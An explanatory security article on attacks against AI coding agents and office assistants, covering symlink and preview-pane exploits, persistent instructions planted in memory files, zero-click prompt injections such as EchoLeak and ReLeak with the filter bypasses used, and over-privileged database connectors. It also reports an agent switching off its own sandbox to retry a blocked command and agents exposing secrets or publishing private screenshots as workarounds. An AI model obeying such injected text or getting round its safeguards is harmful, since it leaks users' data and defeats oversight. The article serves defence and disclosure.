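A year later, attacks using symbolic links also worked against six coding agents. *GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2026, describes a downloaded project with a file that looked like a settings file but was really a link to the list of keys that can log in to the computer. The project's set-up notes included an instruction to add a line to the "settings". When a user told the agent to follow the notes, it added the attacker's key to the list. The attacker could then log in without a password if the computer accepted remote logins.

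Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf wrote the change first and offered the user only a way to undo it. Augment did not ask for approval. Claude Code did, but its prompt named only the harmless-looking file, although the model's reasoning had already identified the real target.

Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw, while Augment and Windsurf had announced no fix when Wiz published. Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model (the set of attacks a product is designed to withstand), arguing that the user had confirmed trust in the folder at the start and then approved the edit. That argument would be reasonable if the prompt had named the right file, but a user who approved an edit to a settings file can hardly take responsibility for a change to the login keys. Anthropic later told Wiz that it had shipped a warning about such links nine days before the report, and Wiz found that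 current versions show one.

Claude Code now shows fewer permission prompts. In its auto mode, a classifier checks each action, blocks those that look risky and lets the rest proceed without asking the user. When Anthropic introduced the mode in March 2026, it recommended using it in isolated environments, according to thezvi's newsletter post *Claude Code, Cowork and Codex #6*. The security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that it has been the default since mid-August. Auto mode spares users the routine prompts that they tend to approve without reading, but the classifier can also make mistakes.

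Agents that operate the mouse and keyboard need a different kind of approval because they can use any program on the screen. Claude Code asks the user to approve each application separately. CodeAnt AI's *A Finder Authorization Bypass in Claude Code Computer Use on macOS* reports that the agent could control Finder, which manages files, and Terminal, which runs commands, even though the user had approved neither. Anthropic has fixed this flaw.

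### Files that run code when displayed

Hidden text in an invoice does nothing unless the model follows it, but an HTML file can contain a program that runs when software displays the page. An ordinary browser prevents a page saved on the disk from reading the user's other files. Several desktop AI tools now have built-in browsers with looser rules, so that the agent can preview its work. Anthropic, for example, extended its desktop app's preview pane to HTML files in April 2026 (MacRumors, *Anthropic Rebuilds Claude Code Desktop App Around Parallel Sessions*, 2026).

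Noma Labs found a flaw in Claude Code's preview pane and named it SneakPeek. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* describes an attack in which a developer downloads a project and asks Claude Code to review a report in it. When the app displays the report, a program inside it reads passwords and keys elsewhere on the disk and sends them to the attacker, without triggering a new permission prompt. The pane was supposed to block such programs, but it did not apply the block to files larger than 256 KB. Noma also got past a filter on local files. After Anthropic closed that route, Noma found another through a web worker, a background program that a page can start. Anthropic gave the flaw a severity of 8.7 out of 10 and fixed it fully in version 1.30096.1 of the desktop app.

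Forever Security found related problems in five products and called the pattern EMBRACE. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* gives the results:

| Product | What a web page or local file could do | State on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Read files anywhere on the disk | Fixed |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Read files anywhere on the disk | No fix |
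| VS Code (Microsoft) | Read files anywhere on the disk | No fix |
| Cursor | Run the attacker's command after the user pressed Enter | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false web address above a fake sign-in form | Fixed on 13 October |

For the first three products, Forever disguised a project as a financial report. When the developer asked the assistant to set it up, the assistant offered a link to an HTML file, and a single click on the link started the attack. Claude Desktop and VS Code confined the page to its project folder but not a web worker that the page started, while Codex had no folder check. The malicious code located files by reading the hidden index files that macOS leaves in folders the user has opened. It collected login keys, access tokens and files of passwords.

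Anthropic and Microsoft both declined Forever's reports because the user had already answered a prompt about whether to trust the project folder. Anthropic rejected the report Forever filed on 23 July but accepted one that Noma filed the next day. Gal Weizman of Forever says the trust prompt "provides zero protection to the user", because an AI tool is unusable in a folder that the user has not trusted. That may be too strong for a developer opening a stranger's code, who at least has a reason to hesitate. It is about right for a shared office folder, where the user decides whether to trust the folder before the dangerous files arrive.

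Unlike prompt injection, these attacks would still work against a model that resisted hidden instructions perfectly. They only require the model to open or link to a file, which is often what the user wants.

### Sandboxes an agent can switch off

In Forever's test, Cursor's sandbox blocked the attacker's command. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. A sandbox protects the computer only if the agent cannot change the sandbox's settings.

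A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own disk, gives stronger separation. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs in one, but it can still reach everything in the user's folders that are attached to it. According to the security company Rapid7, versions of the desktop app up to 1.2278.0 started the virtual machine without checking that its disk was unaltered. Someone who could already run programs as the user could tamper with the disk and keep control of the virtual machine after a restart. That person could probably read the user's files already, so the flaw was more useful for staying hidden than for gaining access.

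### Passwords and keys kept beside the work

These attacks collected files that are common on computers where people write or run software. A .env file is a plain text settings file in a project's folder, and it often contains passwords. An SSH key is a file that lets its holder log in to a server. The settings file of a local MCP server can contain a database's address, user name and password on a single line. An agent that can read this file can get the password and bypass any limits that the connector puts on its queries.

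Desktop AI tools can expose secrets without an attacker. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case that NordLayer found with a monitoring product it sells. An engineer asked a coding agent to review software changes. The project's instructions directed the agent to a .env-style file for one access token, but the file also held production passwords, a token for the personnel system and the login for a business reporting service. The agent read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the agent printed all the environment variables on the computer instead, which exposed more passwords. It then told the engineer that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

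TechRadar does not report that anyone misused the passwords, but they had left the firm, and copies could remain in session records or with the AI supplier. Limiting the agent to the project folder would not have prevented the first ten readings, because the file was part of the project. The project's instructions directed the agent to the file, so the better remedy was to store the one token the agent needed separately from the file's other contents.

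The engineer's agent was probably not unusual. In a small test, Roleke put realistic but fake passwords in six software projects and asked several coding agents to explore the projects and help set them up. Every agent exposed at least one password in every project, on every run. In one project, the agents exposed only one on average, perhaps because the passwords were spread over several files.

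AI tools also create new places for passwords to collect. A security specialist writing for ironPeak found that Claude Code had saved approved commands in a local settings file, including the database passwords and API keys typed into them. The specialist had accidentally published the file with the project's code. Radware, a security company, searched files that people write to instruct AI tools. Its paper *The New .env* reports that 142 of 29,609 instruction files for Google's Gemini (about 0.5%) contained a confirmed or weaker match for a credential. Although the rate is low, the finds across the file types included passwords for production databases, and a single one could be enough to give an attacker access.

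Deleting a secret from a project does not remove it from the project's version history, which keeps every earlier copy. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a test in which GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked credentials, planted nine credentials in a simulated project, some of them only in its history or side branches. In every run where the attacking agent investigated the project, it found eight, including a key that a developer had supposedly removed. The test stopped there because the model refused to use the credentials. In a real intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, another agent went from searching public code to taking data from a company's store of secrets in five minutes.

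Attackers can use an AI tool already installed on a computer to search for secrets. Docker describes malware that looked for a signed-in coding agent, started it with approval prompts turned off, and had it do the search, so the malware needed no scanner of its own.

### Instructions that return in later sessions

Closing an AI tool usually clears its context, but the tool reloads some files when it restarts. An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, sets rules for a project. A memory file holds notes from earlier work, and a skill file explains how to do a particular task. If hidden text in a document gets an agent to write to one of these files, the attack can continue after someone deletes the document.

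Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, studied sources of context in 12 agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They describe each source as a triple (s, ρ, σ), where s is the text, ρ is its role and σ is its scope. The role is the priority level the agent gives the text when passing it to the model. The scope is where the text applies, and it widens from one session to one project to all of a user's projects.

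An attacker gains when text moves from a source j to a source k that has higher priority (ρⱼ < ρₖ) or that keeps the text longer or spreads it further (σⱼ < σₖ). Text from a web page normally has low priority and disappears when the session ends. Once the agent copies it into a memory file in the user's home folder, it can load at higher priority into every later project. Developers train models to favour high-priority text as a defence against injection, so this training makes the model more likely to follow the attacker's text once it is in the memory file.

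Some attack routes do not require the agent to write anything. The version of Claude Code that Li and colleagues tested loaded any CLAUDE.md in the same folder as a file it opened or edited, so a zip archive from a client could contain instructions for the agent. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put the names of files and folders into the context, so an instruction in a file name could reach the model.

Li and colleagues found 282 vulnerable sources across the 12 agents and successfully attacked all of them, using models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The count measures how many places hostile text can enter or be stored, not how often a model follows it. Later versions of Codex and Gemini CLI include some protection.

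Settings files can create similar risks. According to Check Point Research, Claude Code's project settings are shared along with the code, so anyone allowed to change the project can change how the tool behaves on a colleague's computer. Its researchers found that commands attached to those settings could run on the colleague's computer.

An unsafe practice can persist in the same way without an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* covers an investigation by the security firm Glow. Coding agents were trying to show reviewers screenshots of private projects, but GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images, so the agents put them in public storage. At one company the workaround became a skill file, which many agents then used for every task. In 93% of cases the images were under the developer's own username, where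 a check of the company's account would miss them.

### One hostile file in three set-ups

The table compares what one hostile file could reach on the bookkeeper's laptop if the agent could run commands, the model followed the file's instructions, and the barriers worked as intended.

| Set-up | What the agent could read | What it could change | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole home folder, with network access | All the user's documents, synchronised folders, SSH keys and other tools' settings | The same files, programs that start at login, and memory for every project | Any web request, or a synchronised folder that an outsider shares |
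| One project folder, with network access | That folder, including any .env file and version history | The project's files and instruction files | The same routes |
| Sandbox without network access, holding a copy of one project | The copy | The copy | The AI supplier's own service, or files that the user takes out |

Limiting an agent to one folder helps most when the folder contains no passwords. Malicious instructions in one invoice could then expose the other invoices in the folder, but not payroll files stored elsewhere. If the folder contains a database password, the attacker may reach the database as well. The limit must also apply to every command the agent runs. If it applies only to the file connector, an agent that can start another program can still reach the rest of the disk.

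In the third set-up, a stolen password is much harder to send out or use, but the connection to the AI supplier usually has to stay open because the model runs on the supplier's servers. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which Darktrace researchers used this connection. They took the Claude credentials from a compromised computer, sent the agent nine jobs through Anthropic's storage for agents' notes, and had it upload a 1 GB file to Anthropic's servers, where an attacker could collect it. All the traffic went to the address the agent normally uses. The attack required control of the computer first, so an invoice alone would not be enough, but it shows why the tool's own key should stay outside the sandbox.

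No sandbox can stop a false answer, such as a summary that gives the attacker's bank account instead of the supplier's.

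## Cloud mail, drives and chat

People connect an assistant to their cloud accounts so that it can search live mail, files and conversations, rather than a copy of one project in a sandbox. The assistant can search all of these to answer a single question. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant for Microsoft's office software, can draw on the user's mailbox, personal and shared files, and Teams chat messages.

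Outsiders can write to most of these places, often without any action by staff. An assistant can find an email before the employee opens it, and a stranger's invitation may appear in the calendar before anyone accepts it. Outsiders can also share files with employees, and clients can post in chat channels they join as guests. The same accounts hold most of the firm's private data and can send it out, so an assistant with full access to them meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

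The way an assistant finds its material adds to the exposure. The bookkeeper who asked for this week's invoices named a folder, but someone who asks "what did we agree with the landlord?" names no source, so search software selects passages that look relevant. An attacker therefore tries to write text that the search will select.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or follow a link. The victim still had to ask Copilot a question, because the email had no effect until a search brought it into Copilot's context.

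Aim made this likely by sending a very long email. Search software for AI tools commonly splits long texts into passages and compares the meaning of each passage with the user's question. Aim's email had headings on subjects that staff often ask about, such as leave and onboarding, with the attacker's instructions under each one. A question about any of these subjects could retrieve the email.

The instructions told Copilot to take the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the address of an image. Four protections stood in the way:

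| Protection | Purpose | How Aim got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | Stop hostile instructions before they reach the model | Addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Link removal | Delete links to outside sites from Copilot's replies | Used a less common way of writing links and images, which the software did not recognise |
| List of permitted image sources | Let the browser load images only from certain domains, most of them Microsoft's | Used a Teams address that fetches other web addresses on request |
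| Source references | Show the user which documents an answer used | Told the recipient never to refer to the email, for compliance reasons |

When Copilot displayed its reply, the browser requested the image from Teams. Teams passed the request to the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the image's address.

BeyondMachines reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025. The attack became public in June, when a Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Aim had reported it before it affected any customers. Aim co-founder Adir Gruss told the magazine that the team had spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Under both ratings, the attack requires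 no account at the victim's firm and no action by the user.

Ravia calls the underlying fault a "scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation made the model use data from inside it without the user's consent. Ordinary permission checks do not catch this because they test whether the user may open a file, and the user could open every file involved. To Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

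### ReLeak

Cato Networks, a network security company, bought Aim in September 2025, and Aim's research team became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team used AI agents to write and test the hostile prompts, according to Infosecurity Magazine (*Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*).

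Each attack started with an email that the employee never had to open. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email while looking for an answer. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reports that Copilot refused a direct instruction to send data out but complied when the email presented the step as a routine business requirement. Microsoft's injection filter did not stop the disguised instruction. The disguise is hard to detect because genuine business mail often contains such requirements, such as a customer's request to put an order number on every invoice. A filter that rejected them all would make the assistant useless for office work.

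Cato found three ways to get the data out. In the first attack, Copilot put confidential information in the URL of an image in its reply. When the browser loaded the image, Microsoft's Bing search engine requested that URL from the attacker's server, which passed the information to the attacker.

In another attack, Copilot created a document containing a link with the stolen data in its address, and one of Microsoft's background services later opened the link. Cato reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's cloud storage services, and the data could leave after the chat had ended. An employee who watched the whole conversation might therefore not have seen the leak.

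The remaining way to get data out was through the code sandbox, where Copilot runs short programs for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic, but Cato got around the block, and a program in the sandbox sent the data directly to an outside server.

Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed them on these dates:

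| Exit | Catalogue number | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|
| Code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September 2026 |
| Links in generated documents | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November 2026 |
| Image fetched through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November 2026 |

The Bing exit therefore stayed open for at least 87 days after Cato reported it. Microsoft made the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, as Faisal (2026) notes in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. An attacker could have used any of the three exits alone, and Cato did not demonstrate them working together.

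Cato knows of no customers who lost data this way, but a victim might not have noticed. In the image and document attacks, Microsoft's services made the final request to the attacker's server, so a firm that monitored only its own network would probably have missed it.

### Fixing exits one at a time

Between EchoLeak and ReLeak, the security company Varonis found another way to steal data from Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on the business version that could steal emails, meeting details and login codes. The victim had to click one link to Copilot that had a request hidden in its address. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that Copilot searched for the data and put it in an image address. The image loaded while the reply was still appearing on screen, and Bing's image search fetched the address from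 the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed this flaw too.

SearchLeak and ReLeak may have used different functions of Bing, but Bing's domain was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025. Even if every entry looks safe, such a list fails if any service on it will fetch an address supplied by an outsider, because requests can then reach any site on the internet through that service. After the Teams route was closed, the other services on the list still had to be examined.

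The list also could not stop two of ReLeak's exits, because the background service and the code sandbox made their own requests and the list only controlled which images the browser could load. Cato's researchers say that as Copilot gains more ways to act, "that familiar weakness gains more ways out". A supplier that fixes exits one at a time has to repeat the work whenever it adds a feature.

The individual fixes are still worthwhile because each one stops a working attack. Finding another way to get data out takes skill, though Cato's use of AI agents suggests that the search is getting easier. Suppliers cannot rely on repairing the model instead, since nobody has a complete defence against injection. A more general measure is to stop the surrounding software from requesting any address that the model has composed, whichever feature produced it. This would also block some useful images,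 previews and links.

Cato, which sells protection for AI tools and so has an incentive to judge harshly, concludes that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed every attack route in these reports, but more than a year after EchoLeak, an outsider's email could still direct Copilot to private data. Customers could do little about it except limit what Copilot could read.

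### The same pattern in ChatGPT and Gemini

Researchers have carried out similar attacks on other suppliers' assistants. In August 2025, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity demonstrated AgentFlayer against ChatGPT connected to Google Drive. They hid instructions in a document. When the user asked ChatGPT to summarise it, ChatGPT searched the drive for access keys and put them in an image address. OpenAI checked for unsafe image addresses, but the researchers got past the check by using Microsoft's cloud storage, much as Aim had used Teams.

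GeminiJack, a vulnerability that Noma Labs disclosed in December 2025, affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching a company's data. An outsider could plant instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. An employee's later search could then bring those instructions into the model's context, and an image request would send the search results outside the company. Google changed how the product handled retrieved content.

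ShadowLeak, another attack on ChatGPT, used hidden text in an email rather than an image. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how the text told ChatGPT's research agent to find sensitive data in a Gmail inbox and open a web address that contained the data. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request might not appear in logs on the user's computer or the firm's network. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated controlled tests.

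A later variant, ZombieAgent, shows how an attacker can get around a narrow fix. A supplier might let the assistant open only the exact web addresses it has been given, so that it can't add data to them. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), the attacker supplied a list of ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the stolen text.

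### Inherited permissions

An assistant that searches on a user's behalf normally inherits that user's permissions, including any that were set carelessly years ago, so it can expose data even without an attacker.

Suppose that in 2022 the bookkeeper at the thirty-person firm saved the payroll spreadsheet in the shared drive. The owner needed it quickly, so the bookkeeper gave access to "everyone in the company" and never changed the setting back. The spreadsheet is four folders down and has an unremarkable name, and none of the other 28 employees has come across it.

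The firm then gives everyone an assistant. A salesperson asks for help preparing for a pay review. The assistant searches every file the salesperson can open, finds the spreadsheet and includes colleagues' salaries in its reply. It has followed the drive's permissions exactly. The salesperson had been able to open the spreadsheet for four years, but finding it used to take luck or persistence.

Bargury says Zenity has seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, he says permission systems relied on inconvenience to discourage curious people, whereas "agents don't get frustrated or tired". The layoff plans in the headline come from a fictional TikTok sketch, but old sharing settings, public links and overly broad groups commonly cause real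 exposure.

The setting also helps an outside attacker. A hostile email has to succeed with one of two assistants if only the bookkeeper and the owner can open the spreadsheet, but with any of thirty if everyone can. Suppose the attacker emails every employee, and each email has an independent 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one reaches the payroll is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, when two people have access, and 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, when all thirty do.

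In Microsoft 365, a link that works for people in the organisation gives access to those who have the link and use it, but does not put the file into everyone's search results. Giving access to the group "Everyone except external users" makes the file searchable for all staff. An owner who sees "everyone" in a sharing menu can easily confuse the two settings.

If the bookkeeper limits the spreadsheet to two people, it will no longer appear in the salesperson's searches, and 28 of the thirty possible attack routes will be closed. Removing the assistant instead would leave the file shared with every employee, so a thief with any employee's password could still open it. Bargury compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to a game of "Whac-a-Mole" and recommends monitoring what agents do. Monitoring is sensible for a large company, but a small firm may have nobody to read the alerts, and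 it can probably correct the permissions on its few most sensitive folders in an afternoon.

### Live lookup and synchronised copies

A corrected permission may not take effect immediately in every AI tool. A live connector, which Microsoft calls "federated", queries the drive when the user asks a question, so the drive applies its current permissions. A synchronised connector copies files, or text from them, to the AI supplier's systems in advance and searches the copy. This makes searching faster, but the copy must also include a record of who may see each file.

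Suppose the firm uses a synchronised connector that updates every night. The bookkeeper restricts the payroll spreadsheet at ten on Monday morning, and the salesperson asks about pay at eleven. The drive would block the salesperson from opening the file, but the assistant may still answer from Sunday night's copy. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* calls this delay a "stale permissions window". Its length depends on how often the connector updates and whether each update covers everything. A hostile document can also remain in the copy after someone deletes the original.

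Synchronisation also stores a copy of the firm's data in a second place that an intruder could break into. A live connector avoids the large standing copy, but the passages it retrieves still go to the AI supplier and may stay in the chat history. Even a search that retrieves no full document can reveal file names and short extracts. A live connector is the better choice for files whose permissions change often, but it does not protect against a hostile email that the user is allowed to read.

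### Microsoft's comparison of four assistants

On 18 May 2026, Microsoft tested four AI tools on files in SharePoint. It asked Microsoft 365 Copilot and the business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to summarise the same file under different conditions. Several conditions involved sensitivity labels, tags such as "Confidential" that can trigger encryption or other restrictions. Some also involved a rule in Purview, Microsoft's data protection software, that blocked Copilot from processing the file.

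| Condition of the file | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has no access | No access | No access | No access | No access |
| Sensitive content, no label | Read it | Read it | Read it | Read it |
| Sensitive content and label, with a rule blocking Copilot | Blocked | Read it | Read it | Read it |
| Encrypted, user has access | Read it | Could not decrypt it | Could not decrypt it | Could not decrypt it |
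| Encrypted, with a rule blocking Copilot | Blocked | Could not decrypt it | Could not decrypt it | Decrypted a preview |
| Encrypted and open in Excel, with extraction forbidden | Blocked | Summarised it | Not applicable | Summarised it |
| Site restricted to groups that exclude the user | No access | No access | No access | Gave a brief summary from search data |

For ChatGPT and Gemini, synchronised connectors reflect permissions as they stood at the last update. Microsoft did not measure how long that delay lasted.

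Microsoft sells Copilot, and its paper describes the use of other tools as "posing a business risk for Microsoft and its customers". The choice of tests also favours Copilot. A rule written to block Copilot did not block ChatGPT, as one would expect, but the result is a useful warning to firms that have set up such a rule and assume it covers every assistant. Encryption worked more consistently, because a tool that cannot decrypt a file cannot read it through a connector, whether or not it recognises Microsoft's rules. In the Excel test, however, the ChatGPT and Claude add-ins could summarise the encrypted file once the user had opened it.

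The second row matters most for the many small firms that have never labelled their files. All four assistants read a sensitive file that had no label, so changing supplier would not have protected the payroll spreadsheet. Another SharePoint setting, Restricted Content Discovery, hides a site's files from searches by people who have not used them recently. All four assistants failed to find such a file, so the setting could have kept the spreadsheet out of the salesperson's results while the firm corrected its permissions.

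The paper covers only SharePoint files, not email or chat, and does not test resistance to hidden instructions. It presents keeping data inside Microsoft 365 as a security advantage of Copilot, but ten weeks after the tests, Cato began reporting the ReLeak flaws, which allowed data to be sent outside Microsoft 365.

From 21 January 2026, a coding error let Copilot summarise confidential emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders, despite Microsoft's own labels and rules meant to exclude them. Microsoft told Fox News that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see (*Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*). VentureBeat reported that Britain's National Health Service was among the organisations affected. Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February.

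## Internal databases and private networks

When an assistant searches a shared drive, the drive checks whether the user may open each file. A database often cannot check the user's permissions, because the connector logs in with its own account and the database applies that account's permissions no matter who is asking.

### From a question to a query and back

Suppose the thirty-person firm keeps its customer records in a database and links the assistant to it. The bookkeeper asks, "Which customers owe us more than £1,000?" The database only accepts SQL, so the model has to translate the question, a task known as text-to-SQL. Connectors for this job commonly offer tools that list the tables, describe their columns and run a query, as Vivek (2026) explains in *MCP Servers for SQL*. The model looks up the names it needs and then writes something like this:

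```sql
SELECT name, balance FROM customers WHERE balance > 1000;
```

The model chooses the query. It could just as well request every column in the table, and the bookkeeper would probably not notice.

The connector sends the query to the database using the user name and password that someone entered when installing the connector. The database checks what that account may read, but it doesn't receive the bookkeeper's name or the question.

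The connector returns the rows to the model's context, which usually means sending them to the AI supplier. If the query selected whole rows, the context also holds addresses and bank details that never appear in the answer.

### An account that can read more than the person asking

The person installing a connector may well give it the administrator's account because it works on the first try. A salesperson with no login for the accounting software can then ask the assistant for customers' bank details, and the database will return them. This exposure doesn't require an attacker, but an outsider whose text reaches the model can use the same account through it.

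Telling the model to respect each person's role is a weak substitute for limiting the database account's permissions. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) points out that a database's access checks are deterministic, while a model's output varies. It also finds that text-to-SQL models are built to write correct queries, on the assumption that the database's permissions will filter them afterwards. Those permissions don't filter anything if the connector logs in as the administrator.

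Researchers have begun to test whether models can apply access rules themselves. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026), the model must decide whether a role permits a request and, if so, write a query that stays within that role's permissions. A model that did this well would prevent many accidental disclosures. Hidden instructions can still change a model's decision, but they cannot give a limited database account permissions it lacks.

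### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis showed how much damage such an account can do. Willison (2025) describes the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. The demonstration used a hypothetical business that kept its customers' support tickets in a database hosted by Supabase, a service for app developers. The same database had a private table of access tokens for other services.

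Customers, support staff and a developer's coding assistant, Cursor, each used the database through a different account. According to Pomerium, a company that sells access controls, customers could only create their own tickets and messages, and support staff could read and answer tickets but not open sensitive tables. Row-level security, a database feature that decides row by row what an account may see or change, enforced the limits on customers. Cursor connected through Supabase's MCP server with the service_role account, which is exempt from row-level security by design.

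The attacker submitted a support ticket containing instructions for the assistant. When the developer later asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, Cursor read the attacker's text and followed it, reading the private table and adding its contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker could then read the tokens by opening the ticket.

The account had permission to run every query. A support agent who read the same ticket and tried to follow its instructions could not have opened the table of tokens. The attack also needed no email or web access, because the data left through the database itself. One connector therefore met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

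Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it describes as "fully enforced", but concedes that the connector had higher privileges in this case. Row-level security worked as designed, but it did not restrict the assistant's account, which was exempt from it. Supabase also stated that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

By September 2025, Supabase offered a read-only mode, a setting that limits the connector to one project, and a choice of which groups of tools the model can use. Its recommended configuration already included the first two in July, when Willison wrote about the attack. Supabase had also wrapped query results in warnings to the model and tried using classifiers to detect dangerous content. It found that these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. It planned to add access tokens with narrower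 permissions, a stricter mode for live customer data, and a connector that applies a project's existing row-level rules.

Read-only mode would have stopped this theft because the assistant could not have written to the ticket. It would not stop the assistant from reading the tokens and sending them out through another connection.

Supabase's main advice is to keep AI agents away from production data, the live records a business runs on, and to use test or anonymised data instead. This works for a developer building an app, but not for a bookkeeper who wants to know what real customers owe. The bookkeeper's firm therefore has to limit what the connector's account can do.

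### Why "read-only" can fail

"Read-only" can refer to a rule in the connector or to the permissions of the database account. Anthropic's reference connector for PostgreSQL relied on a connector rule. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains how a single request could bypass it.

The connector ran each of the model's queries inside a read-only transaction, a group of commands during which PostgreSQL blocks any change, and then sent a command to undo whatever had happened. However, it accepted several commands in a single request, so the first could end the read-only transaction and the next would run without the restriction. Datadog used this to delete every table in a test database. The undo command could not restore the tables because no transaction was open by then.

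Datadog's fix sends the query in a form that PostgreSQL accepts only if it contains one command, and closes the database connection after every call. Zed Industries, which maintained its own version of the connector, released the fix on 9 April 2025, the same day it received it. Anthropic had received a report of the flaw from another researcher in November 2024, eight days after the connector's release. Anthropic corrected the source code and archived the project on 29 May 2025, but never updated the packages that people install. In August, the vulnerable package still had about 21,000 downloads a week.

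An account without permission to delete tables would have prevented the deletion, but not every kind of interference. Datadog also used the flaw to set a one-millisecond time limit on a shared database connection, which made other users' queries fail until the connector replaced that connection.

Other connectors have failed in similar ways:

- Amazon's PostgreSQL connector had a list of forbidden commands, but the list was incomplete. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reports that SQL hidden in content could change data despite the read-only setting.
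- The same connector could run operating system commands on the database's host if the firm managed its own PostgreSQL server and had given the connector a powerful enough account, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026).
- ProxySQL's read-only tool let a second command rename a table. Sawicki found that the tool's reply showed only the result of the harmless first command.
- In the connector for the Apache Doris database, the check examined only the first part of a query, and Akamai found that an attacker could add SQL through the field for the database's name.

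Vivek reports that the researcher Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around the read-only restrictions of 14 SQL connectors, including the official one for MariaDB. Vivek's company sells a hosted alternative, but the AWS and Datadog findings show the same weakness.

A connector that inspects queries has to recognise every harmful command in every form the database accepts, and one omission is enough to let a harmful command through. A database account, by contrast, can do only what the administrator has granted. AWS therefore recommends a dedicated account with minimal privileges, "so that the database itself enforces the boundary regardless of what SQL reaches it". The connector's check is still useful as a second barrier.

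### One hostile request, before and after

Suppose the firm's customer table has 400 rows, with columns for name, town, balance, bank details and delivery note. Customers can write and read their own delivery notes on the firm's website. An attacker registers as a customer and, in the delivery note, writes an instruction for any AI that reads it to copy every customer's bank details into that note.

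At first, the connector uses the administrator's account. The firm then creates a view, which is a saved query that people can use like a table, and an account that may read only the view:

```sql
CREATE VIEW customer_summary AS
  SELECT name, town, balance, delivery_note FROM customers;
CREATE ROLE assistant LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON customer_summary TO assistant;
```

The administrator also sets a password for the account and allows it to connect to the database and use the schema (the named group of tables) that contains the view. In the next table, we assume that the model obeys the delivery note every time.

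| What the model attempts | With the administrator's account | With the limited account |
|---|---|---|
| Read the attacker's delivery note | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Read the bank details | Returns all 400 | The database refuses |
| Write to the attacker's delivery note | Succeeds | The database refuses |
| Delete the customer table | Succeeds | The database refuses |
| Read every name, town and balance | Succeeds | Succeeds |

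The attacker can no longer reach the bank details or use the database to send data out. The names and balances could still leak if the assistant can send mail or open web pages through another connection. The bookkeeper's question does not require delivery notes either, so the firm could drop that column from the view, which would keep the attacker's text from reaching the model through this connection.

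This protection depends on the account having no other permissions, including any that the database grants to all accounts. The AI tool must also be unable to read the administrator's password. AWS also recommends making the account's transactions read-only by default. A PostgreSQL session can override that default, so withholding write permissions matters more.

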